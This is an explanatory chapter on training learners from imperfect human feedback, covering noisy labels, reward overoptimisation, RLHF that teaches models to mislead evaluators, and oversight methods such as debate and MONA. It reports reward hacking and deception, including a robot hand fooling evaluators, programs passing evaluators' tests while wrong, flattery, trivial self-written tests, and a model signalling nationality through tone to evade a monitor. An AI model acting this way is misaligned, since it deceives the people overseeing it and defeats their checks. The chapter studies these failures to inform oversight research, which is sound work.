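Nobody labels thousands of frames without slips. Suppose the instructor flips each label with probability e, whatever the state. A good state then has an expected label of

(1 − e) × 1 + e × (−1) = 1 − 2e,

and a bad state has one of −(1 − 2e). Every expected reward is the true reward multiplied by the same number, so the expected return of every policy is multiplied by it too. While e is below one half, that number is positive and the best policy stays the best. With 10 per cent errors, good states average 0.8 and bad ones −0.8. With 40 per cent, the averages shrink to 0.2 and −0.2, and the reward model needs many more labels to detect the difference. At 50 per cent the labels carry no information.

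Real errors often lean one way. Let e₊ be the chance that she calls a good state bad, and e₋ the chance that she calls a bad state good. A state with true reward r (either 1 or −1) then has an expected label of

(1 − e₊ − e₋)·r + (e₋ − e₊).

The last term shifts every reward by the same amount, like the extra 0.2 from the over-generous instructor in the corridor, so it is harmless in lane-keeping but can ruin a task that ends. Suppose the corridor instructor labels every forward step correctly but calls one backward step in five good, so backward steps average −0.6 instead of −1. With γ at 0.9, stepping back and forth beside the goal then earns a discounted total of about 1.58, while entering it earns 1, so the learner never enters. If she also called one forward step in five bad, she would make more mistakes, but the two kinds of error would balance and the learner would go to the goal.

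Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, show how to remove this bias when the error rates are known. The learner replaces each label with a corrected reward:

- for a label of +1: (1 − e₋ + e₊)/(1 − e₊ − e₋)
- for a label of −1: −(1 − e₊ + e₋)/(1 − e₊ − e₋).

In the corridor, e₊ is 0 and e₋ is 0.2, so praise still counts as 1 but criticism counts as −1.5. The average reward for a backward step is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1.5) = −1, which is the correct value.

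The correction makes individual rewards more extreme, so the learner needs more of them. Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of samples needed, which grows with 1/(1 − e₊ − e₋)². This factor is about 1.6 when the error rate is 10 per cent in both directions, 6 at 30 per cent and 100 at 45 per cent. The method breaks down when the two error rates add up to 1.

They tested the correction on CartPole, a standard problem in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. The correct reward is +1 for every step, and an attempt ends when the pole tips too far or after 200 steps. A program changed some of the rewards to −1. The table gives average scores for Q-learning. The learner that used corrected rewards was given the error rate.

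| Rewards turned into −1 | Score with uncorrected rewards | Score with corrected rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 170.0 | 165.8 |
| 30% | 134.9 | 149.3 |
| 70% | 56.6 | 177.6 |

The collapse at 70 per cent follows from the formula. At that rate a step averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the learner loses less by letting the pole fall. At 10 per cent the average is still well above zero, and the correction didn't help.

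When the error rates are unknown, the method estimates them by taking the most common label for each action in each state as the truth and counting the labels that differ from it. On five Atari games, this raised average scores over uncorrected rewards by 85 per cent when the noise level was 10 per cent, and by 81 per cent when it was 30 per cent. But not every game improved. At 30 per cent noise, the learner's score in Seaquest fell from 409 to 262.

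Both versions assume that errors are equally likely in every state. An instructor who usually misjudges one kind of state would make the estimate wrong, because the majority label there would be wrong and the program would count her correct labels as errors. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) uses a more general noise model, which allows errors that change which policy is best. But any method has to assume something about the errors. Wang and colleagues cite a proof by Everitt and colleagues that any learner can be misled if the rewards may be corrupted in any way.

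### Wrong feedback and missing feedback

*Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) compared wrong feedback with missing feedback. After each action, a simulated teacher told the learner whether the action was correct. The tasks were sorting objects with a robot's two hands and finding the way through a maze. The table shows the number of steps within which the learner had learned the task in 99 per cent of successful runs.

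| Teacher's feedback | Object sorting | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 503 | 393 |
| 10% wrong | 892 | 871 |
| 30% wrong | 4,065 | 5,681 |
| 50% wrong | Not learned | Not learned |
| Missing for 10% of state–action pairs | 3,492, but 784 of 1,000 runs failed | About 11,000 |
| Missing for 30% of state–action pairs | Not learned | About 16,000, but 414 of 1,000 runs failed |

Wrong feedback mostly slowed learning, as expected from the calculation above. Missing feedback did more damage, probably because the program drew its errors anew at every step, so later feedback could outweigh them, while a pair that the teacher never commented on stayed without feedback however long the learner practised.

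Adding a separate reward for completing the task largely solved this. With it, every maze run succeeded, however little feedback the instructor gave, and the sorting runs that missed the best solution still found one with a single unnecessary step. An instructor who can recognise success but only some of the steps towards it should therefore reward both completion and the steps they recognise.

Najar and colleagues also had the teacher indicate the correct action with gestures, whose meaning the robot had to work out. With 30 per cent of the feedback wrong, the gestures cut the sorting time from 4,065 steps to 643. They are little use to an instructor who cannot do the task, though, because she has to know the correct action before she can indicate it.

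### Mistakes about particular states

If the instructor keeps misjudging one kind of state, her labels can put two states in the wrong order.

Suppose the instructor gives +1 to states she judges good and −1 to states she judges bad, and mislabels 10 per cent of ordinary frames. On one stretch of road, an old line is still visible beside the new one, and there she calls the wrong position good 95 per cent of the time. Good states elsewhere average a reward of 0.8, but the bad state on this stretch averages 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so the learner prefers it, and more labels strengthen that preference. If such frames make up 1 per cent of her sample, her overall accuracy falls from 90 per cent to about 89 per cent.

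There is a guarantee if the learned reward is close to the true one in every state. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε. For any policy, the two returns then differ by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

The learner picks the policy with the highest learned return. That policy may look better than it is by ε/(1 − γ), and the truly best policy may look worse than it is by the same amount, so the learner can lose at most

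2ε/(1 − γ),

or 20ε when γ is 0.9. If the reward is never off by more than 0.05, the loss is at most 1, on a scale of returns that runs from −10 to 10. Wang and colleagues use a bound of the same form, which also covers errors in the learner's estimate of where its actions lead.

High accuracy on a test set doesn't provide this guarantee, because ε is the error in the *worst* state and accuracy is an average. At the steering experiment's 97 per cent accuracy, the reward still has the wrong sign in some frames, where it may be off by nearly 2. With an error of 2, the formula allows a loss of 40, which is no guarantee because the best and worst returns differ by only 20.

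The learner also doesn't visit states in the same proportions as the test set. If the labelled hour included three seconds on the hard shoulder and the reward model mistook all of it for the designated lane, the error would affect about 30 of 30,000 frames and lower the accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. But a learner that drove on the hard shoulder for whole laps would receive +1 throughout, when the correct reward is −1.

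A weaker, more realistic requirement is that the reward model be accurate in the states that the learner's policy and the best policy visit. The argument for the bound compares only these two policies, so the loss cannot exceed the discounted errors they encounter. The model can be very inaccurate in all other states. The instructor can check its accuracy in the states the learner visits by labelling the learner's latest attempts.

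If no recording shows the best method for doing the task, the reward model may undervalue that method and the learner may avoid it. The instructor's labels would not reveal the problem. An instructor who can perform the task could demonstrate the method and see how the model scores it, but one who cannot has to hope that the learner finds it by chance during practice, and then has to recognise that it is good.

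### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Engineers who train language models usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that these pairs often come from a fixed benchmark, while during training the reward model scores answers the learner writes. If the learner's answers differ substantially from those in the benchmark, the measured accuracy can be misleading.

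Their main result concerns a different problem, which remains even when the accuracy is perfect. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give almost the same score to all the answers that the learner is likely to write. The learner then has hardly any reason to change. Razin and colleagues measure this by the *reward variance*, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean over the learner's own answers. They prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

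(reward variance)^(−1/3).

For example, suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, and the learner gets a share q of the questions right purely by chance. The variance of the score is 4q(1 − q), which is 1 if the learner is right half the time and about 0.004 if it is right once in a thousand attempts. Other things being equal, the minimum time is about six times as long in the second case, and the actual time may be far longer. This is a precise version of the fifth condition, that the learner has to reach states where progress shows.

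They also prove that learning from a perfectly accurate reward model can be slower, by any margin, than learning from an almost completely inaccurate one. The proof applies to a simplified learner with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, but experiments with language models of up to eight billion parameters fitted the theory. In some experiments, a learner did better with a substitute reward than with the true one because the substitute gave the learner's answers more widely spread scores.

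Variance depends on the learner as well as the reward, so a reward model that teaches one learner well can be nearly useless to another. Human trainers who praise a poor attempt because it beats the last one give inconsistent labels, which makes their rewards less coherent but can still help a beginner learn. A trainer who held the beginner to a fixed standard and called every attempt bad would be perfectly coherent and teach it nothing. Asking the trainer to choose between two attempts partly avoids this problem, since one failure can still be better than another.

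### When mistakes are expensive

Najar and colleagues warn that a robot exploring by itself can damage objects or hurt people. Better labels don't remove this risk, because the robot has to try an action before anyone can judge it. For example, an instructor can label a crash −1 only after it happens.

An instructor who cannot do the task can't take over the controls in an emergency as a skilled driver can. She could label states for a safety network like the one in the steering experiment, but someone has to provide the examples of danger. Outside a simulator, she may need a separate safeguard, such as a slow robot or an automatic stop.

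### Letting people guide only the search

A reward normally both determines which behaviour is best and guides the learner's search for it. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) separates these two functions. In its method, HuGE (Human Guided Exploration), people influence where the learner explores but not what it finally learns to do.

The task is to reach a given goal, such as a block on a shelf. People see two states that the learner has reached and say which is closer to the goal. From these choices a model learns to estimate the distance f(s) between each state and the goal, using the Bradley–Terry formula. The learner then picks a state to return to, with a probability proportional to

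exp(−αf(s)),

where α sets how far it relies on the estimates. It goes back to that state, acts at random for a while and adds whatever it reaches to its record.

If α is 1 and three states have estimated distances of 1, 2 and 3, the learner returns to them with probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Even if people get the order exactly backwards, the state that is actually closest still gets about 9 per cent of the visits.

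The policy learns from the record by *hindsight relabelling*. The program relabels each stretch of behaviour with the state the robot actually reached, and the policy learns to copy the actions that led there. If the robot was aiming for the shelf but dropped the block on the floor, the attempt failed, but it is a correct example of how to get a block onto the floor. A mistaken human judgement can send the robot to explore the wrong corner of the room, but it doesn't make what the robot learns there false.

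Torne and colleagues tested HuGE on six simulated tasks with computer-generated comparisons. It ended up about as successful as a version that always chose the best state to explore from, and did better than learners that practised on a reward model trained on comparisons. A noisy reward can have several peaks. A learner that climbs the nearest one may never leave it, whereas HuGE keeps visiting all of them. In MIT News' *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots*, Torne describes the ordinary learner as taking the reward function "too seriously". When the researchers added errors to the comparisons, HuGE took longer but still succeeded.

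For a simulated kitchen task, 109 people in 13 countries gave 2,678 comparisons at times that suited them. Thirty comparisons took less than two minutes on average. The robot learned better from the human comparisons than from computer-generated ones, perhaps because people considered factors that the simple formula behind the computer's answers left out. (MIT News connects the 109 people with tests on real robot arms, but the paper says they took part in the kitchen task.) A real robot learned to pick up and place objects with about 130 labels over 20 hours, and to draw with 150 labels over 6 hours.

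These results are encouraging for instructors without expertise, but the robots in the kitchen and in the real world also started from five demonstrations. The demonstrations didn't have to be expert, though someone had to be able to give them.

Torne and colleagues say that the policy still converges on the best solution if the feedback is wrong or absent, only more slowly. In practice it may never converge, because the learner would have to find the goal by unguided exploration, and methods that explored this way did much worse in their tests.

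HuGE also needs a goal that can be described as a state to reach. That excludes lane-keeping, which has no final state, and tasks where how the robot acts matters as much as the result, such as reaching a shelf without knocking over a vase on the way.

### Measuring progress with another policy

Judgements of progress can also be automated. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) studied language models that solve mathematics problems in several steps. A program can check the final answer, but that gives the learner only one signal for the whole solution. To reward individual steps, they measured how much each step changed another model's chance of finishing correctly.

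They call this other model the *prover*. It completes the solution many times from just before the step and many times from just after it. If 3 out of 10 completions from before the step are correct, and 6 out of 10 from after it, the step makes progress of 0.3. The step's reward is thus an advantage, A_μ, like the feedback in COACH but calculated for the prover's policy μ instead of the learner's. In practice, a trained model predicts these advantages, and the learner receives them in addition to the reward for the final answer.

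Choosing the prover is the hard part. A very weak prover fails after any step, and a very strong one succeeds after any step, even one that merely restates the question, so neither can separate useful steps from useless ones. Using the learner itself as the prover adds nothing to what ordinary reinforcement learning already computes from the final answers.

One way to build a stronger prover is to let the learner try K times and keep an attempt that passes the check. If a single try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose the learner finishes correctly 30 per cent of the time after a useful step and 10 per cent after a useless one.

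| Tries (K) | Success after the useful step | Success after the useless step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| 4 | 76% | 34% | 42 points |
| 32 | Almost 100% | 97% | 3 points |

A prover with four tries separates the steps twice as clearly as one with a single try, and a prover with 32 tries barely separates them. When Setlur and colleagues used such provers to guide a small model's search for solutions, four tries worked best, ahead of 2 and 32.

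They prove that a prover helps when its advantages meet two conditions. The advantages must vary enough across the steps the learner takes, which is close to what Razin and colleagues later required of reward models. They must also not conflict too much with the learner's own advantages, so the average over those steps of A_μ × A_π, the prover's advantage times the learner's, must not be too negative. For example, a prover that is good at algebra might gain from turning a geometry problem into equations, while a learner that is bad at algebra gets stuck there.

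The second part is necessary because a badly matched prover can pull the learner in the wrong direction. Potential-based shaping avoids this because its extra rewards cancel over a whole attempt, but this method credits each step only with its own change.

The condition does not require the prover to be better than the learner. Among three models of increasing size, the middle one was a better prover for the largest than the largest was for itself. In reinforcement learning, the smallest model was the best prover for both learners tested, and it continued to help them after they had surpassed it. Compared with rewards for final answers alone, the step rewards made reinforcement learning five to six times more sample-efficient and raised accuracy by more than 6 per cent.

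When the researchers rewarded each step by a strong prover's chance of success, instead of the change in that chance, the learner ended up only rephrasing the question. Rephrasing keeps a strong prover's chance of success high, so the learner got a good reward at every step without solving anything. Similarly, if the learner in the corridor is rewarded for its position, it can keep collecting reward while standing still.

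This is good evidence that a weak performer can be a useful judge of progress, but the prover had help that many human instructors lack. A program checked its completed answers, and the prover could retry each problem from any point as often as necessary. A person might imitate it by asking whether she could finish more easily from the learner's current position than from the previous one. That could work for someone who sometimes completes the task, such as a mediocre cook judging a half-made sauce. Someone who has never solved a Rubik's cube would answer "no" after almost every move, and her answers would be as uninformative as those of a prover that always fails.

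## What happens when the instructor can no longer tell good work from bad?

The project that taught a robot to do backflips from people's choices also trained another simulated robot to grasp an object. OpenAI reported in 2017 that this robot instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object. The evaluators saw a flat image that didn't show how far away the hand was, so they approved what looked like a grasp.

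A learner repeats whatever earns approval. Suppose that in its first 1,000 attempts the hand never grasps anything, but in 10 of them it happens to stop in front of the object, and the evaluator calls those 10 successes. She is right about the other 990, so her accuracy is 99 per cent. But only those 10 earn a reward, so the learner makes more attempts like them. Once it stops in front of the object every time, her accuracy is zero, although she is judging as she did before. Stopping in front of an object is also easier than grasping it, so the learner is likely to discover how to do that first.

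The learner can learn to exploit a mistake that the instructor makes consistently, but not a random one. Having the instructor label the learner's latest attempts can correct a faulty reward model, but it doesn't help here because she would approve the attempts that exploit her mistake.

### Pushing a reward model too far

A trained learner can go wrong because the reward model does not match the instructor's judgement, or because her judgement is wrong. Researchers can measure the first kind of failure without human participants.

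In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of a human judge. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then either selected answers that the smaller models scored highly or trained a language model to produce them. The gold model's score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this *overoptimisation*.

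The simplest way to optimise is to write n answers and keep the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues measure how far this moves the learner from its starting point by

d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n),

and found that the gold score closely follows

gold score = d(α − βd).

Here α reflects how much the smaller model's advice helps at first, and β how quickly the advice goes bad. The score peaks when d is α/(2β). With α at 1 and β at 0.25 (values chosen only for easy arithmetic), it develops like this:

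| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.0 | 0.75 |

So choosing from 22,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from 10. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers and confirmed it with 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d(α − β ln d), which also rises and then falls.

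Ordinary noise would not produce this fall. If the smaller model's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher score would still mean a better answer on average. With equal amounts of noise and real variation, each extra point would bring half a point of real improvement, so the gold score would rise more slowly but wouldn't fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have some other form or that something besides noise is at work, which fits the idea of a learner finding and exploiting particular errors.

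Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no clear law for the effect of more data, so an engineer can't calculate how many comparisons would be enough. Leaving out the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted methods that train a language model directly on people's choices.

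In these experiments, however, the gold model is right by definition. A human instructor can be wrong, and a perfect copy of her judgement would include her mistakes.

### When approval rises and accuracy does not

Training a language model on people's judgements is usually called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's answers better or only more convincing.

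The experiment had two tasks. In one, the model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers, and ten students with Python experience judged the programs. Judges had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, and they earned more when they were right. Those judging programs could run them on their own tests.

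These evaluators measured the effect of training but did not supply the reward. For the questions, the reward came from a model trained either on earlier human judgements of the same task, made without a time limit, or on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, it came from an automatic test designed to imitate hurried evaluators.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
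|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of the same task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely rose in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

The programs show most clearly how this happened. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, out of an average of 34. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the evaluator's first test. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, even though the model had never seen those tests. The programs had also become harder to read, which made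 the evaluators rely on their tests even more. The evaluators spent slightly longer on each program than before and still made more mistakes.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. But the evaluators were short of time rather than skill, and the study didn't compare people of differing ability, so we can't tell from it how much worse someone who cannot program would have done.

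Chandna, Fluri and Carroll also raise a serious objection to the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and report that the reward models for the questions received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model in training did receive the passage, but it was cut so short that in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases it no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model could therefore hardly learn to be correct, and could increase its reward only by becoming more persuasive.

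Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. Another run kept the newer model but cut the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on the choice of model or prompt as well as on the missing text.

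They tested only the version with general preferences and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. The programming result is less doubtful because the cuts affected only about a third of the problems. Even so, a tight limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to follow.

Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic, because people who evaluate long documents often don't have time to read them. That is true of some evaluators, but because the information was missing, the experiment is weak evidence that RLHF normally teaches models to mislead. It is somewhat better evidence about an instructor who cannot see whether an answer is correct, especially when the learner can't find the correct answer either.

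Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that products that learned from users' reactions have behaved misleadingly. Flattery is the best-documented example. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people tended to prefer replies that matched a user's beliefs and that training on such preferences sometimes made a model less truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had made the model excessively flattering.

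Evaluators mistakenly reward other things besides agreement. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of top-rated replies to more than 80 per cent. In a test about products for sale, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### Mathematics that few people can judge

Some work is so specialised that only a handful of people could judge it, even with unlimited time and information.

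On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, and each result took about as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of reasoning. Experts may need months to review a single major result.

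OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within 24 hours (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two others. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The quick corrections show that experts can find mistakes in this work, but they don't show how many mistakes remain.

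Poor writing can also make work hard to judge. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Roland Bauerschmidt describes some of the texts as AI rubbish that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them to him. A colleague of Melissa Lee, another mathematician, could not understand the paper on one of his own favourite problems. A reader may reject a correct proof because it is badly written, or accept a wrong one because it is written well. If the learner were rewarded for mathematicians' approval, it could earn more reward by improving its prose, whether or not its proofs were correct.

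About 42 per cent of the main results in the collection come with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so nobody has to rely on a reader's impression of them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable, and worries mainly about the unchecked majority.

After a formal check, people only have to judge whether the formal proof establishes what the paper claims, but they can still get this wrong. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so the computer had not checked the argument that readers were studying. Hansen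 thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, but not in the way the paper describes. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

A valid proof also doesn't have to be new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out. Judging novelty and importance still requires someone who knows the field.

### Giving the instructor back her judgement

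The simplest remedy is to show the evaluator what she was missing. OpenAI fixed the robot hand problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate, so a hand in front of an object no longer looked like a hand around it. The fix was easy because the researchers had noticed the trick and knew what the picture lacked.

A well-chosen example can do the same for a program. Suppose two database queries are supposed to list the customers who bought something in May, and one of them wrongly includes people who got refunds. Someone who can't read either query can look at a table of five customers and say which names belong on the list. Her answer identifies the correct query. Zhong and others, in a 2023 paper that Wen and colleagues cite, report that non-programmers can label programs indirectly through examples of this sort. The examples must be ones where right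 and wrong programs give different results. The simple tests that Wen and colleagues' evaluators wrote often didn't separate the two.

*Critiques*, in which a second model points out possible mistakes, extend the idea to flaws that nobody has thought to test for. If a critique is that a program crashes when a list is empty, the evaluator can run it with an empty list. McAleese and colleagues reported in 2024 that language-model critics help catch bugs in model-written code.

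The instructor still has to be able to confirm the critic's complaints, and a critic with the same blind spot as the first model will miss the same errors. If the instructor also trains the critic by approving its complaints, it may learn to make complaints that sound convincing, just as the first model learned to give convincing answers. Wen and colleagues note that in 2022 Saunders and others tested critiques on subtle, misleading errors, but that most research on helping evaluators has not done so. These methods have therefore been tested least on the errors that instructors most need help finding.

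*Decomposition* splits a task into parts small enough to judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks that people can neither demonstrate nor evaluate directly. Its method, *iterated amplification*, splits a hard question into several easier ones, has the learner answer those, and uses the combined answer as a training example for the hard question. Once the learner can answer questions of that difficulty, the method can use them as parts of still harder ones.

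For example, nobody can check in three minutes whether a 5,000-word story supports an answer. But ten people (or ten copies of a model) could each read 500 words and report anything relevant, and an eleventh could decide from their notes. The method fails if the answer depends on the tone of the whole story, which might not show in any single section. Small errors also add up. If a conclusion needs 100 parts to be right, and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, all of them will be right only about 37 per cent of the time.

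Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei report that their method efficiently learned complex behaviour on algorithmic problems. This supports the training procedure, but algorithmic problems are unusually easy to divide, so the result gives little evidence about whether people can divide up a business plan or a medical diagnosis. A Lean proof is perhaps the best current example of a task successfully divided into parts, because each step is so small that a computer can check it. The Navier–Stokes case shows that someone must also check how the parts relate to the original claim.

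In a *debate*, two models argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Exposing the other's mistakes helps each model win, so the judge doesn't have to find them herself. If one debater claims that a character in a story was in Paris, the other can quote the line that puts him in London. The judge can settle this disagreement without reading the rest of the story.

Results for debate are mixed. According to Wen and colleagues, Parrish and others (2022) reported that two-turn debates did not help people answer hard reading questions, while Michael and others (2023) and Khan and others (2024) reported that debate did help, the latter with more persuasive models. Chandna and colleagues point out that the judges in Khan's experiments also didn't see the whole story, but had other information to compare the arguments with. That information may be essential, because even if a debate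 reduces a disagreement to one line of text, a judge who can't check the line can only choose the better speaker.

All of these methods aim to improve the reward by making the instructor's verdict more accurate. They replace one judgement she can't make with smaller ones she can. They don't help when the task can't be broken down into such judgements, or when nobody knows which ones matter.

### Limiting the damage

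Other methods accept that the instructor will approve some bad work, and try to prevent the learner from taking full advantage of it.

One option is to optimise less. Since the gold score rises before it falls, a learner that stops early may keep most of the benefit. Engineers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though they warn that this result may depend on the settings they used. But choosing when to stop requires some measure of true quality, which an instructor who can't judge the work doesn't have.

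A more ambitious option changes what the learner plans for. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA* ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), combine a learner that looks only one step ahead with an overseer who considers the future. In each state s the learner takes the action a with the highest

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. Nothing that happens afterwards affects the reward for the action.

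This is close to TAMER, whose learner also chose the action with the highest predicted feedback. Farquhar and colleagues cite MacGlashan and colleagues for the finding that people's feedback often contains foresight, and Knox and Stone for the finding that a learner can optimise such feedback one step at a time. Knox and Stone wanted to stop a learner from walking in circles to collect praise, whereas Farquhar and colleagues want to stop it from carrying out a multi-step plan that earns a high reward in a way the overseer wouldn't want and may not notice.

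One of their tests resembles the robot hand. On a small grid, a learner has to push one of two blocks into a hole, which earns 1 point. It loses 0.01 points for every step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the attempt when it detects a block going in. If the learner first pushes a block in front of the camera, it can get both blocks into the hole and earn 2 points. This raises the total score as long as it takes fewer than 100 extra steps, and a learner that planned far enough ahead did it. A MONA learner pushed in one block, as intended. It gets no reward for blocking the camera, because the benefit comes later and the overseer doesn't consider the move useful.

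In a second experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It got one reward for tests that were valid and correct, and another for a program that passed them. Suppose thorough tests and trivial ones both score 0.9 for validity, but the model's programs pass half of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training uses the total reward, which is 1.4 with thorough tests and 1.9 with trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the validity score, which is 0.9 for both, so the model has no reason to make the tests trivial. In the experiment, the MONA model earned less reward than the ordinary one but wrote programs that did better on independent tests.

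The third test involved an evaluator that can see everything and still fail to notice a problem. A language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. With ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and the monitor rarely penalised it. With MONA, the decisions didn't depend on nationality, and the model did about as well as is possible without using nationality.

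In all three tests, both kinds of learner received the same feedback. MONA removed the learner's incentive to prepare tricks, but it didn't make the overseer better at noticing them.

The approval must not depend on what actually happens next. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the model again learned to signal nationality through its tone. Automatic measures of progress, such as Setlur and colleagues' provers, could have the same problem. Those provers relied on a program that could check the final answers. Where the final check can be fooled, a prover would reward steps that help to fool it.

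MONA doesn't help when a single action is enough to deceive the overseer, such as a flattering reply or a program that lists the expected test results instead of solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step tricks are often easier to detect, and they advise designers to make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. They claim only that MONA stops training from rewarding bad behaviour that takes several steps, not that it guarantees good behaviour.

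MONA also makes the learner depend more on the instructor's foresight. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. A MONA learner would probably never have learned to play it, because no overseer would have approved. The approval doesn't have to be perfect. In the grid test, a learner with very noisy approval could still do well if it looked a few steps further ahead, but not far enough to discover the camera trick. But an instructor who cannot do a task may misjudge most of the moves that prepare for success, like someone who criticises the car in Mountain Car for reversing. A MONA learner would then fail at the task, whereas ordinary training might have found a solution, or a trick that the instructor mistook for one. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for systems whose plans people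 can no longer follow. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough.
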